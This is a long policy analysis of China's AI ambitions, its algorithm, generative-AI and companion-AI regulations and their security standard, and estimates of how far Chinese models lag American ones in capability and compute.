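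The last belief was that hardly anyone in China discussed AI ethics or safety. Ding found calls for "strong regulations" in the Tencent book, along with a detailed discussion of the Asilomar principles, guidelines for beneficial AI from a 2017 conference in California. At a seminar to launch the book, one legal scholar argued for dealing with AI's legal problems early, while another thought people should embrace the technology and not worry too much. Ding also reported evidence that supported the belief. Only one of the more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference worked for a Chinese institution, as did only 3 of the 3,462 researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons.

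Ding still thought the plan showed a clear ambition to lead the world in AI, and he considered it reasonable to suppose that China saw AI partly as a contest with the United States. Chinese planners followed American policy closely, and some analysts thought the Obama administration's AI reports had influenced the plan. But Ding thought economic benefit was the main immediate motive. He found Chinese officers who expected AI to transform war, though he found no settled military doctrine and little material evidence that the transformation had begun.

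### Objections to the language of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if no race was under way. It could make each side more suspicious, make cooperation harder, and so help start the race it described. An actual race would tempt developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict.

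Transformer reported a small piece of evidence for the first effect, though its article is based on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opened with the claim that the United States was in a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant told the American researcher Samm Sacks that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark can't show how large the effect is, and avoiding the word "race" would not stop a rival that really was racing.

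Kerry McInerney, also at Cambridge, argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that American talk of an AI arms race draws on the old racist idea of a "yellow peril" from Asia and casts the United States and China as opposed civilisations. If she is right, some readers will accept weak evidence about China because it fits a picture they already have. That is a good reason to check claims about China more carefully, though a claim worded with prejudice can still be correct about chips or drones.

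### The case for alarm

People who found the plan alarming could quote it directly. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wrote of first-mover advantage and of "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". These passages count against the claim that Americans invented the competition.

A 2024 essay from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, makes the case unevenly and is strongest on surveillance. It describes police checkpoints across Xinjiang, with facial recognition and a huge biometric database, which the authorities use against the Uighur minority. The plan did not create that system, but in it the government openly asked for more technology of the same kind, and readers who worried about this in 2017 were right to. The essay also lists new military research centres and joint laboratories with universities, which suggest that the plan's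 section on defence was more than a formality.

But the essay describes Chinese AI as "centralized and regimented", a picture Ding had corrected six years earlier. It also says Xi set aside "$150 billion in government funding". The plan includes no such funding, but its 2030 output target for the core AI industry is worth almost exactly that much in dollars, so someone has probably mistaken the target for a budget. The essay further claims that any AI private companies in China develop automatically belongs to the army. In the plan, the State Council asked officials to "encourage" civilian researchers to join defence projects, which would be unnecessary if the army already owned their work.

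The view that the plan was a bid for industrial and technological leadership, with military and police uses for AI, has held up well. The text gave little support to the view that it was a bid for AGI, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment sees the same practical approach to AI in the 2025 AI Plus policy. Ding was right about the plan's origins and about how many competing interests were behind it. His index has held up least well, because the number of phone users is no longer considered a good measure of a country's AI.

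His remarks on hardware have held up better. He noted that China depended on foreign suppliers for graphics processors, the best chips for training AI, and that none of its ten leading chip companies specialised in them. He thought catching up might take a long time, "if it happens at all". In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

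## What China's algorithm and generative AI rules show about state priorities

In its 2017 plan, the State Council aimed for China to have its first AI laws by 2025. China still has no general AI law, but since 2022 its regulators have brought in binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, chatbots, labels for AI-generated content, and AI companions. In one respect, these rules are better evidence of the state's priorities than the plan, because officials writing a rule have to decide how much to burden companies and for what purpose.

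In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) complains that foreigners seldom engage with what the rules require. Some dismiss them because Xi and the Party can ignore their own regulations. Others use them to promote their own plans. Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" when he announced that he would start regulating AI.

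| In force | Subject | Main duties of companies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | File the algorithm, promote approved content, let users switch recommendations off |
| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis", meaning synthetic text, images, audio and video | Label content that could mislead, check users' real names, file the algorithm |
| August 2023 | Generative AI services | Keep out banned content, use lawful training data, pass a security assessment |
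| September 2025 | Labelling | Mark AI-made content visibly and in the file's hidden data |
| July 2026 | Human-like interaction | Protect minors, give users an easy way out |

### News feeds, delivery riders and deepfakes

The rule on recommendation algorithms originated in a dispute over news. In 2017 the Party began targeting ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, because algorithms in its news apps decided what each user saw, and the Party feared losing its power to set the public agenda. The rule requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and adjust lists of trending topics by hand.

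Much of the rest of the rule protects workers and consumers and has little to do with news. Academics and journalists had documented how algorithms pushed food delivery riders into dangerous work, and regulators responded with protections for workers whose schedules and pay depend on an algorithm. The rule also bars companies from using algorithms to charge some customers unreasonably more than others or to get users addicted.

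The rule also created algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties" or the ability to mobilise people (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*). Within ten working days of launching such a service, a company must tell the CAC what type of algorithm it uses and where, and submit its own assessment of the algorithm's safety. Sheehan adds that it must disclose the training datasets. If the filing is complete, the CAC has thirty working days to accept it and publish a filing number. On paper, this is registration rather than permission, because officials can reject only incomplete filings. Some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, traces the filing duties in the later rules on deep synthesis, generative AI and labelling back to this rule.

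Sheehan traces each provision in finished rules like these back to its origins. He describes a "policy funnel" with four layers: real-world events, the ideology of Xi and the Party, a "world of ideas" in which scholars, journalists and companies argue, and the bureaucracy. Proposals move back and forth between the layers.

The deep synthesis rule, for example, began with face-swap videos that caught the Chinese public's attention and got regulators thinking about deepfakes. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), the concern moved through the bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020, while regulators took stopgap measures against particular apps and asked policy analysts and technical bodies to study the options. Deepfakes became a priority because the Party already saw them as a threat to its control of information. Tencent, which had products to protect, popularised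 "deep synthesis" as a blander name than "deepfakes", and the rule's title uses the term. The CAC wrote the text, and the industry and public security ministries co-signed it.

Sheehan thinks Xi left the details of the AI rules to others, partly because state media have not credited him with directing them, although they often describe him as directing policy in other areas. The rules also lack the uncompromising character of policies Xi ran himself, such as zero-Covid. Negative evidence like this can mislead, but Sheehan can also trace many provisions to particular scholars and think tanks. Xi's best-known contribution is his 2018 call for AI that is "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable". Sheehan added the brackets because the Chinese word, *anquan*, can mean either.

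### How the generative AI measures changed between April and August 2023

The CAC finished the deep synthesis rule on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rule covered chatbots in principle, but its drafters had been thinking about deepfakes, and labels meant for fake videos do not help much with false text. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft measures for generative AI, with comments open until 10 May. Companies and legal experts also discussed the draft in public, and *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng) treats those statements as a guide to what their submitted comments probably contained.

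The final measures took effect on 15 August. The table compares them with the draft. The draft text comes from *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023). The final text comes from *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

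| | Draft, April 2023 | Final, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
| Training data | Providers must be able to "ensure" its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
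| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | For services that can shape opinion or mobilise people |
| After banned output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for instance by retraining | Stop it, correct the model and report it promptly, with no fixed deadline for the correction |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | None beyond those in other laws |
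| Support for industry | One short article | Three articles, covering shared computing power and public training data among other things |
| Issued by | The CAC | The CAC and six other bodies |

Language models sometimes produce false statements, and no developer knew how to prevent this entirely. Under the draft, a developer would have been in breach if its chatbot gave the wrong date for a battle. Under the final measures, the developer could answer that it had worked to reduce such errors. The change to the training data requirement has the same effect, because a company can't guarantee the truth of text copied from millions of websites but can show that it filtered out some of the low-quality text.

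The change in scope may be smaller than it looks in English. Huang and colleagues translate the draft as applying to the development of AI products "and to" services for the public. The Chinese sentence has only a comma there, so it can also mean that the draft covered people who developed or used such products to serve the public. If so, the final measures made explicit an exemption that the draft had implied. Either way, since August 2023 these measures have not stopped a laboratory from training a model of any size that it does not offer to the public.

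Regulators kept the power to suspend a service, which was always a much bigger threat than fines. The highest fine in the draft was worth roughly $14,000, which a large company would hardly notice.

The final measures also kept nearly all the political controls. Providers still have to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or separatism. The measures added harm to the nation's image to the list of banned content, and required the CAC to arrange for non-compliant foreign services to be blocked. They dropped one loosely worded ban, on content that "may upset economic order or social order".

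The pattern suggests a bargain in which the CAC kept its controls on political content and industry was excused from most of the requirements it could not meet. Sheehan, writing between the two versions, described scholars, companies and officials openly discussing how to keep content controls effective without stifling the industry. The signatories also fit this reading, since the CAC published the draft alone but was joined on the final measures by the NDRC and the industry ministry, the two bodies Lee describes as favoring speed. The science ministry also signed, though it had not signed the previous two rules.

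This evidence is circumstantial. The two texts do not show who asked for which change, and the CAC may have dropped the accuracy requirement simply because somebody explained that it was impossible to meet. The CAC also routinely brings in other ministries at the end to win their support and make a rule easier to enforce.

Chinese regulators do not always soften a draft. Between August and December 2021 they made the recommendation algorithm rule mostly stricter, adding a ban on using algorithms to obstruct competitors, protections for elderly users and a prohibition on fake news, though they removed a ban on discriminatory user tags. The government was cracking down on large technology platforms that year. By mid-2023, when regulators softened the generative AI draft, officials were thinking about China's standing in AI and its prospects for growth. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but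 they fit Singer and Sheehan's view that policy swings between control and growth depending on how confident leaders are in the country's technology and economy.

### Test questions, pass rates and the word *anquan*

The measures require a security assessment but leave its content to a technical standard. China's cybersecurity standards committee published a first version in February 2024, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Companies were to assess themselves against it and submit the report when they filed. A fuller national standard, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended and not compulsory. But it was written to support filing and testing, so a company that needs to file has little reason to treat it as optional.

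A company first checks a random sample from each source, such as a website, before collecting text from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company cannot use that source. It checks again after collection, then filters everything that remains. The 2025 standard's chapter on training data omits a line from the 2024 version that banned using information blocked under China's cybersecurity laws.

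During training, the company has to treat safe output as one of the main measures of quality. For example, it can keep a bank of questions likely to provoke bad answers, use them to improve the model and retest it after each update. Finally, at least 90% of the model's sampled answers, before any filter the company adds, must be free of all 31 risks on an official list. The model also has to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all the others, so a company can't pass by having it refuse every awkward question.

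Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, which must take this test, helped write the 2025 standard that sets it. Other contributors included a research institute of the public security ministry and Zhang Linghan, a law professor whom Sheehan identified in 2023 as an influential voice in Chinese debates on AI regulation.

What the exam tests depends on the meaning of *anquan*, which can be translated as "security" or "safety". The Chinese drafters titled their document "Basic security requirements" in English. CSET's translators chose "safety" because they thought the text was mainly about preventing accidents rather than deliberate abuse. Either translation would leave English readers surprised by the first item in the list of risks.

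Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, pointed this out in July 2025. He was replying to three people who saw Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety converging. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Scott Singer found a "strong similarity" between Chinese and foreign thinking about safeguards, and cited a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Sheehan argued that Chinese policy documents were starting to include international concerns under the heading of *anquan*.

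Colville examined the standard, which ten of those 17 companies had worked on. It requires a company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and add new ones every month. Its list of 31 risks begins with violations of core socialist values, such as "undermining national unity and social stability". One of the main bodies behind the standard had helped write a set of sample questions, sold as a supplement to it. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a danger to national unity.

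He then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's model recommended some but added official views. When asked about Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that Taiwan had a "democratization process".

Asking three models a few questions is a small test, and the sample questions are not part of the standard. But the standard's own list of risks is enough to prove Colville's main point. When a Chinese company promises to test its models for *anquan*, that includes testing them for political obedience, so a foreigner who translates the word as "safety" can think the two sides agree when they don't.

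His evidence is strongest against Clark's claim that the two sides worry about the same risks. It is weaker against Sheehan, because a category can include both political content and catastrophic risks. The 2024 version of the standard covered both. It included advice for companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for uses in making biological or chemical weapons. But it had test questions and a pass rate for political content, and only advice to be careful for AI that copies itself. That advice was in a chapter of general provisions, which the 2025 standard doesn't have.

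### Companions, and the general law that has not come

Regulators have kept adding rules for particular uses of AI. In December 2025 the CAC published draft measures on AI that imitates human personality and keeps up an emotional relationship with its users. The final version took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the CAC issued it jointly with the NDRC, the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator.

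Providers of human-like AI services may not generate content for minors that encourages unsafe behaviour or provokes extreme emotional reactions, as Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports. They must also give users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. The draft rules did not cover companies' internal use or products for overseas customers, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, sees these rules as a move beyond the earlier focus on content, algorithms and data, towards emotional dependence and manipulation.

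Measures on ethics review followed a similar course in March 2026. Organisations whose AI work may raise ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and some work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health needs outside expert review. Because the duty depends on the work's ethical risk, not on whether the public can use the result, it may apply to some research that the 2023 measures do not cover.

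The general AI law has been much slower. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would start preparing one, and by that August Chinese scholars had their own proposal, which specialists examined in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). Sheehan was too optimistic in thinking that an official draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024 and that revising it would take another six to eighteen months. Years of narrow internet rules had led up to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, and he expected AI regulation to follow the same path faster.

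The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI. But none of the 14 draft laws it listed for submission to the legislature is an AI law, according to National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The phrase may therefore mean a set of laws instead of a single one. The Cybersecurity Law has included provisions on AI since January 2026, and in August legislators began reviewing a chapter on self-driving cars for the Road Traffic Safety Law. The chapter would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations while the car drives itself, according to Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road Traffic Safety Law*.

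Chinese legislators passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities at the session that closed on 6 November 2026. On AI, they ratified an agreement setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Some Chinese commentary defends the delay. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, a July 2026 Mondaq article, recommends dealing with one sector at a time and moving to a national law once conditions allow. Its priority for now is removing legal barriers to AI development.

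### Censorship, safety or growth

The simplest reading of these rules is that they are censorship. The CAC exists to control online content. A company must file if its service can influence public opinion, regardless of how capable its model is. Zou and Zhang, who study law and communication, also conclude that the 2023 measures are mainly about the safety and security of information content.

Censorship doesn't explain the rules on delivery riders, unfair prices or leaving an AI companion. Sheehan lists control of information as the overriding goal and leadership in AI as another, but he thinks many of the scholars and officials involved are dealing with the same social problems as their counterparts abroad, within much tighter political limits. He gives much less weight to the idea that China regulates to set an example to the world. A government with that aim would probably not have started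 with recommendation algorithms, which were not a major subject of international debate.

Beijing has shown that it will accept some delay and expense in AI development to keep control, but it has yet to show that it would accept a great deal. Sheehan describes the Party as believing that a technology must be tamed before it can be productive, and the April 2023 draft showed that the CAC, at least, was ready to impose demands that no chatbot could meet. Some Americans predicted that year that regulation would hold China back. But once the likely slowdown became clear, the government as a whole kept the political controls and gave up much of the rest. Companies must still spend time and money filtering data and testing answers.

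The rules show more concern for some dangers than for others. Regulators have acted against fraud, addiction, impersonation and the emotional manipulation of children, and there is no good reason to doubt that their concern is sincere. The binding rules and the standard used to apply them contain much less on catastrophic risks. Officials have gone further on these risks in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding.

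The interpretation that fits the most evidence is that officials tighten regulation when they feel secure and relax it when growth matters more. It accounts for the strict final rule of 2021, the loosened measures of 2023 and the lack of a general AI law. But political controls hardly loosened, even in 2023, and despite the concern for growth, regulators added rules on AI companions and ethics review in 2026, after the AI Plus policy had called for AI adoption across the whole economy. Those rules restrict particular products and practices without making it much harder for a factory or a hospital to use AI, so officials could impose them and still pursue growth.

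### What is known about enforcement

In June 2023 the CAC published a list of 41 deep synthesis providers that had filed with it, according to Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023). The list included a customer service system at the delivery company Meituan and one of Baidu's large models. It shows how regulators use filing to make companies identify themselves.

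Filing for generative AI seems to have become stricter in practice than on paper. The final measures dropped the draft's wording that assessment must come "before" a public service begins, but according to the China Media Project, no company can legally launch a model in China until it has filed with the CAC and met its standards. If so, a procedure that began as registration now works more like a licence. Under the 2024 version of the standard, a company that builds on someone else's model needs that model to have completed filing too, which makes it hard to build a Chinese service on an American model.

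Colville's chatbot tests are indirect evidence that companies take the political requirements seriously. He asked his questions in English and reached DeepSeek's model through an outside provider instead of the company's own app. The model still gave the approved kind of answer, which suggests that its developers trained it to do so rather than relying only on a filter for Chinese users. Alibaba's more helpful answer suggests that companies have some latitude, or that this kind of training doesn't always work.

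The CAC's ability to enforce the technical requirements is less certain. At early meetings with companies about their algorithms, CAC officials "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and company staff had to use metaphors to explain them. The officials have presumably learned a good deal since, but CSET still thinks it unclear how far they can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. A regulator can ask a finished chatbot 2,000 questions much more easily than it can check whether a company sampled every source of its training data.

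Evidence of punishment is even scarcer. A lack of published fines could mean that companies obey, that the CAC settles problems privately before a launch, or that it does not look very hard for violations. Anyone who cites the text of a Chinese rule as proof of how Chinese companies behave is assuming that they comply.

### What the rules can reveal about AGI

The rules don't show whether China's government is racing to build AGI or has no interest in it. They set conditions for services to the public. The 2023 measures don't limit a model's abilities or the computing power used to train it, and they exempt developers who don't offer their models to the public. A secret AGI project would not need to file anything with the CAC, so the absence of any mention of AGI in the rules is no evidence that China isn't pursuing it. The exemption for research isn't evidence of an AGI project either, because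 officials had an obvious reason to spare ordinary laboratories the paperwork.

The rules show more about what the Chinese state can do. The CAC has a registry of algorithms, deals regularly with the main developers and can keep a product off the market. If Xi came to believe that some kinds of training were dangerous, his officials would have to write a new trigger for regulation, perhaps based on computing power or tests for dangerous abilities, and learn how to inspect a laboratory instead of a chatbot. But they already have companies that are used to disclosing how they train their models, and a committee that can turn a general instruction into tests.

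Since 2022, Beijing has imposed content rules and filing requirements on Chinese AI developers that their American competitors don't face at home. This contradicts a crude version of the claim that China will not slow down, in which Beijing would never put its own AI companies at a disadvantage. But a company waiting for approval to release one model can keep training the next, so these delays need not slow progress toward AGI at all.

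Chinese regulators gave way on accuracy, deadlines and fines, but hardly at all on political control. The best argument for expecting Chinese restraint would build on that firmness. An AI system that nobody could control would threaten the Party's power as well as everyone else's. If leaders took that possibility seriously, they might be as stubborn about it as they have been about subversion, but nothing in the binding rules shows that they do.

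## Estimates of Chinese AI capability before and after DeepSeek

Chinese developers' capabilities are easier to check than their government's intentions, because anyone can test a model once it is public. China specialists have still misjudged those capabilities, most visibly in Toner, Xiao and Ding's *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) in *Foreign Affairs*. Helen Toner worked at CSET, and Jeffrey Ding had written the 2018 report on China's AI plan.

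Toner, Xiao and Ding were answering a warning that AI executives had begun to give Congress. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that regulation might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". In its summary of their article, CSET calls such fears overblown. The three argued that Congress should regulate anyway, because Chinese language models were years behind American ones and their developers faced tighter restrictions.

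Chinese AI researchers had said that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind, and the models themselves seemed to confirm this. WuDao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as OpenAI's GPT-3, and *Forbes* covered it enthusiastically. But the count was inflated because WuDao combined the predictions of several models. Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with only recorded examples, and early users found that it struggled with basic mathematics.

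The article also described the obstacles developers faced. It reported 17 Chinese language models built with chips from the American company Nvidia and only three with Chinese chips. Developers relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting foreign research. The CAC's draft rules of April 2023 could seriously burden them, and censorship forced them to make their models more cautious and less useful. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

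Ding had been right to be sceptical before. Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, reported his view that China's strength in AI was exaggerated, contrary to the conventional wisdom that it was close to leading the world. An article in China Leadership Monitor made a similar criticism of a report by Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, which asked whether China was beating the United States to "AI supremacy". Toner, Xiao and Ding recalled the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on a Soviet lead that did not exist.

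### What V3 and R1 showed

DeepSeek, a then little-known Chinese company, released the language models V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. V3 saves computing power by using only a small share of its parameters, 37 billion, for any one piece of text. It also saves memory by compressing its record of the text it has already read.

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each problem, a program scored them, and training made the model more likely to produce answers like the higher-scoring ones. A model trained this way works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had demonstrated such "reasoning" a few months earlier with its o1 model, but had published little about how it was done.

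Most of the excitement was about the low cost of training. DeepSeek reportedly trained its model for $6 million while American companies were spending tens of millions, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The $6 million was what the chip time for V3's final training run would have cost if DeepSeek had rented the chips. It left out salaries, earlier research and experiments, and the further training that produced R1. These omissions are large, because most of the computing power that AI developers pay for goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The $6 million is comparable with an American company's bill for a single training run, but not with its research budget.

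Even on a fair comparison, DeepSeek had trained capable models with relatively little compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, about a sixth of its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test scores into one, the March 2025 update of V3 scored 137, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Epoch estimates that R1 took a tenth of the training compute of o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

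### Which of the 2023 claims survived

The claim that China was years behind did not hold up. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. The claim may therefore have been wrong when it was made, unless the Chinese models of early 2023 were too weak or too little tested to be included in the index.

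The claim about regulation has also held up poorly. Regulators softened the draft rules within about two months of the article, and DeepSeek built its models under the milder version. Political censorship remained, but banning topics such as Tiananmen does little to stop a model from learning mathematics.

Qian points out that Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so Chinese and American developers begin by training on largely the same, mostly Western, internet text. The main difficulty with data turned out to be getting specialised data for the later stages of training. Chinese companies still have to buy this data because their own data industry is at an early stage.

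Toner, Xiao and Ding were right that China depended on American research and chips. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia hardware. But their description of Chinese researchers as mostly tweaking other people's work was too narrow. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, which is otherwise about how much Chinese laboratories copy, says they lead the world in research on making models more efficient, and gives V3's memory-saving method as an example.

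Many people made the opposite mistake after DeepSeek released R1, concluding that China had caught up. R1 did briefly match the best American model in February 2025, according to a Stanford report that The Next Web (2026) summarises. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but a model can do well on tests and still be of limited use. They think the Chinese models of summer 2026 are much more useful.

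### How far behind Chinese models are

Recent estimates of the gap range from about three to nine months, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI has published several, listed by date in *Open-weight models*. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The highest estimate comes from a trade press article, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026).

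| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on the ECI, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on the ECI, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and American closed models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
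| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | Up to 9 months |

Many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so people often treat the lag of open models as China's lag. The two lags can differ because Alibaba offers one of its strongest models only through its own service and OpenAI has released an open model. Epoch's estimate of four months corresponds to 8 points on the ECI, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch estimated it at about three months.

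AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did about as well as the best American models released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. In the network it describes most fully, an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and none has active defenders. It also warns that the results can't support conclusions about other abilities.

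Both of AISI's figures are smaller than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. But American models had just made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and it would not predict whether open models would match them. The next major Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came out in July 2026, and Axios responded with *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart then tested Kimi K3 together and found it well behind the leading American models on cyber tasks. The Axios article also acknowledges that newer American systems could restore some of the lead.

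Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Stanford's figure for March 2026 was 2.7%, based on ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The top American model was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464. The percentage means very little, because such ratings have no natural zero. By the usual formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would choose the American model about 56 times in 100. Epoch reports that voters preferred GPT-5 to its cut-down version, GPT-5-mini, at about the same rate, although the smaller model does quite a bit worse on some other tests. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3% and calls it the lowest on record. A gap of that size is compatible with Chinese models lagging by half a year.

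The estimates in months also have weaknesses. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, objects that the ECI and American government tests run every model in the same simple set-up, while developers train their models to work inside more elaborate software. Epoch warns of an error in the other direction, because models trained on other models' answers may do better on standard tests than elsewhere. Six or seven months is a reasonable central estimate for late 2026, and the latest figures suggest the gap is growing. Graylin's estimate of two to three months looks too short.

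### The gap in computing power

American developers have far more computing power than Chinese ones, but the exact multiple is unreliable. ChinaTalk cites a sixteenfold advantage for the leading laboratories. 80,000 Hours gives the same figure for the whole country, while *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) describes it as training compute and attributes it to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Parrack's ninefold figure compares the two countries. Epoch compares individual companies and finds that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

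The gap in chip production is wider. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US produces about fifty times as much AI computing power as China, and expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but mostly they rent them in data centres abroad. In 2025 four engineers took suitcases full of hard drives holding their training data on a flight from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Toner, Xiao and Ding had noted in 2023 that renting, which would do most to ease the shortage, was legal.

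### Why following is easier than leading

A tenfold or sixteenfold disadvantage ought to leave Chinese models further behind than they are. The usual explanation is that China is a fast follower. A developer trying to match an existing result already knows it is possible, and can often work out the method from a few published hints. Epoch gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months.

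Matching a result also takes less compute as time passes. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates from models of 2023 to 2025 that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates, a developer that learned of every improvement as soon as anyone did could match a model 8 to 12 months after its release with a sixteenth of the leader's training compute. That delay is fairly close to the lag that Epoch measures.

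Followers can also train their models on the leader's answers, a practice usually called distillation. The weaker model imitates a stronger model's solutions to hard problems instead of finding its own by trial and error. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its best model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, but it has an interest in the issue because it sells those models and wants Congress to outlaw the practice.

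The Institute for Progress estimates that China's shortage of compute alone would put it about 13 months behind, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. Saif Khan, a lawyer who became an authority on chips, also thinks the gap would almost double without distillation. Epoch finds the evidence patchy, and guesses that distillation lets a developer use several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

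The 13-month estimate assumes a sixteenfold compute advantage, or four doublings, which implies that each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. If American companies gave up half their compute, they would lose about that much of their lead. But Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, whose author is not a China specialist, equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, so the rate is far from settled.

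Distilling other companies' models may not help China get ahead. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from doing it. The Chinese outlet LatePost, as relayed by AI Under Heaven, paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but that it would be "difficult to truly surpass" the leaders that way. The Information, an American publication, reported a different motive for the ban, which was to avoid angering the White House. Epoch adds that a follower that has nearly caught up is better placed to overtake the leader if it then makes a breakthrough of its own.

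### What would happen if the United States paused

If American companies stopped, Chinese developers would probably take some months to match the last American models. They would then have to make every further advance themselves, with perhaps a tenth of the compute. Their models would still improve while American models did not, but more slowly than before.

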